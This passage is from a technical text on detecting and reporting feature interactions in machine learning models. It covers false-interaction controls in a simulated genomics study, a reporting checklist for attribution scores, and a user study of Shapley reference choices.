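A more recent method, Diamond, aims to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) argues that deep learning lacks meaningful p-values for interactions, so Diamond works from a ranked list of interactions instead. It first adjusts the interaction scores to remove main effects and biases unrelated to the outcome.

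### False interactions in a 2020 genomics study

Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) show in *Look at the Loss* why such controls are necessary. They generated 100,000 random DNA sequences of 100 letters. They added one motif (a short pattern to which a protein binds) to a quarter of the sequences, a second motif to another quarter, both motifs to another quarter, and neither to the rest. The networks had to predict a count that measures how strongly the proteins bind.

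In the additive control, a strong match to either motif adds about 100 to the expected count, and both together add 200. In the positive control, one motif adds about 60 and both together add about 170, an interaction of about 50. For each control, Finkelstein and colleagues trained 45 convolutional networks, using three architectures, three strengths of regularisation and five random seeds. They removed a motif by replacing it with random letters that did not resemble it, and calculated the four-term difference.

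The first test, taken from earlier work, compared the interactions with those at the same positions in shuffled sequences. In all 45 networks trained on the additive control, the interactions between motifs were much larger than in the shuffled sequences, so this test would have wrongly counted them as real. Shuffled sequences were the wrong comparison because shuffling destroys the motifs and therefore their main effects, and the false interactions were largest where the main effects were large.

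Unrealistic inputs cannot easily explain these errors, because the training data included sequences with both motifs, with either one and with neither. The output scale was part of the cause. The networks predicted a transformed count, $2\sqrt{y + 3/8}$, which Finkelstein and colleagues converted back to a count before measuring interactions. If the true count is 0 with neither motif, 100 with either one alone and 200 with both, the counts have no interaction, but their transformed values have an interaction of $-10.5$. The network must learn this value exactly for the measured interaction to be zero. If it learns an interaction 5% too strong, it predicts about 193 instead of 200 for sequences with both motifs, and the measured interaction is about $-7$.

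Finkelstein and colleagues proposed a different test, which involves subtracting the interaction from each prediction and checking whether the error on held-out data rises. They tried a paired version, which compares the errors sequence by sequence, and an unpaired version, which compares the two distributions of errors. They also repeated the experiment with padding, which adds blank positions at the ends of a sequence so that the network can recognise motifs there. The table shows how many networks had a useful interaction according to each test.

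| Test | Positive control | Additive control, no padding | Additive control, padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 90 of 90 | 1 of 45 | 19 of 45 |
| Unpaired | 90 of 90 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

In the 20 additive-control networks that the paired test got wrong, the interaction improved predictions, seemingly by compensating for errors in the main effects, even though the true function had no interaction. The unpaired test avoided this mistake because the improvements were small compared with the spread of errors. It might also miss a real but weak interaction, as the positive control tested only a strong one. Finkelstein and colleagues warn that the unpaired test's perfect result may not generalise, and recommend checking whether an interaction improves predictions across several architectures.

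Retraining alone would not have exposed the problem, because without padding the average false interaction tended to be strongly negative across the networks. This was apparently because they had trouble recognising motifs near the ends of sequences. The networks were small and the data were simulated, so the error rates may not apply to larger models or real genomes.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that assign a score to each feature. They do not present it as an agreed standard, and it does not cover interactions. Most items also apply to interactions, some with the additions listed in the last column.

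| Item | For single-feature scores | Additions for interactions |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | The model, the input and whether the output is a logit, probability or loss | None, but the scale can reverse the sign |
| R2. Features and display | What counts as a feature, and whether scores are signed or absolute | Which interactions the grouping hides |
| R3. Reference | The baseline, or the source and number of background rows | The other references tried, with the range of scores |
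| R4. Masked model | Baseline, marginal, conditional or other | For a conditional reference, the fitted model and its error |
| R5. Path or sampling | The integration path, or how the method samples sets of features | The contexts used for each pair and their weights |
| R6. Axioms | The mathematical properties that hold | Whether the score is pure, full or an index in between |
| R7. Approximation | Samples, random seeds and uncertainty | The standard error of the interaction itself |
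| R8. Sanity checks | Whether scores change when the weights or training labels are random | Whether the ranking of pairs changes |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Tests that remove features or slightly change the input | Planted interactions and additive controls |
| R10. Known failures | Problems likely in this setting | Double counting and spurious interactions from correlated inputs |

R9 needs the most change because its usual tests check scores for single features. R8 also needs care because a network with random weights can have interactions too. The check should therefore test whether the trained network's scores differ from the random network's, not whether the random network's scores are zero.

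In a worked example of a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey note a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio and warn that marginal Shapley values understate their joint effect. Researchers who give a similar warning about an interaction should not assume a direction, because correlation increased the marginal interaction of the ReLU unit in the earlier example but decreased that of inputs 1 and 2 in Fumagalli and colleagues' test.

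The report can be short. For the invented loan scores, it could give the pure interaction between income and debt as 0.34 in the logit for default, measured for one applicant using 1,000 rows from all applicants as the reference. It could add that the score was positive and ranked first under four references, ranging from 0.22 to 0.34. It would also need to include the standard error and the results of the controls.

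### Why the clearest explanation may not be the most accurate

Researchers might also choose a reference by asking users which explanations they understand. In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants saw a case's risk score and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was risky, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts.

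They rated the product reference, called "Joint-Marginal" in the audit, the clearest. The table gives odds ratios, which are relative to explanations of average clarity in the clarity column and to no explanation in the other two. An odds ratio of 1.52 would raise the share of clear ratings from 50% to about 60%.

| Reference | Clarity | Confidence | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
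| Mean baseline | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Product | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The conditional reference raised confidence the most but left accuracy almost unchanged, which could encourage people to rely too heavily on the model.

A clarity rating also does not measure whether an explanation describes the model correctly. The participants saw the final scores but not the masked inputs behind them, so they could not notice that the product reference had combined values that never occur together. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that this reference worsens the problem of unrealistic inputs. They suggest that people may find explanations of the model's own behaviour easier to follow than ones that involve complex distributions.

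The ranking by clarity is uncertain. If the estimates are independent, the gap between the product and marginal references is only about 1.5 standard errors. A neural network also approximated all the Shapley values to compute them fast enough for practical use, and it was less accurate for the conditional reference, identifying the correct top feature in 63% of cases, compared with 82% for the product reference. The participants may therefore have been judging the quality of the approximation as well as the reference. They never saw an interaction score, so the audit doesn't show which reference would make interactions easiest to understand.
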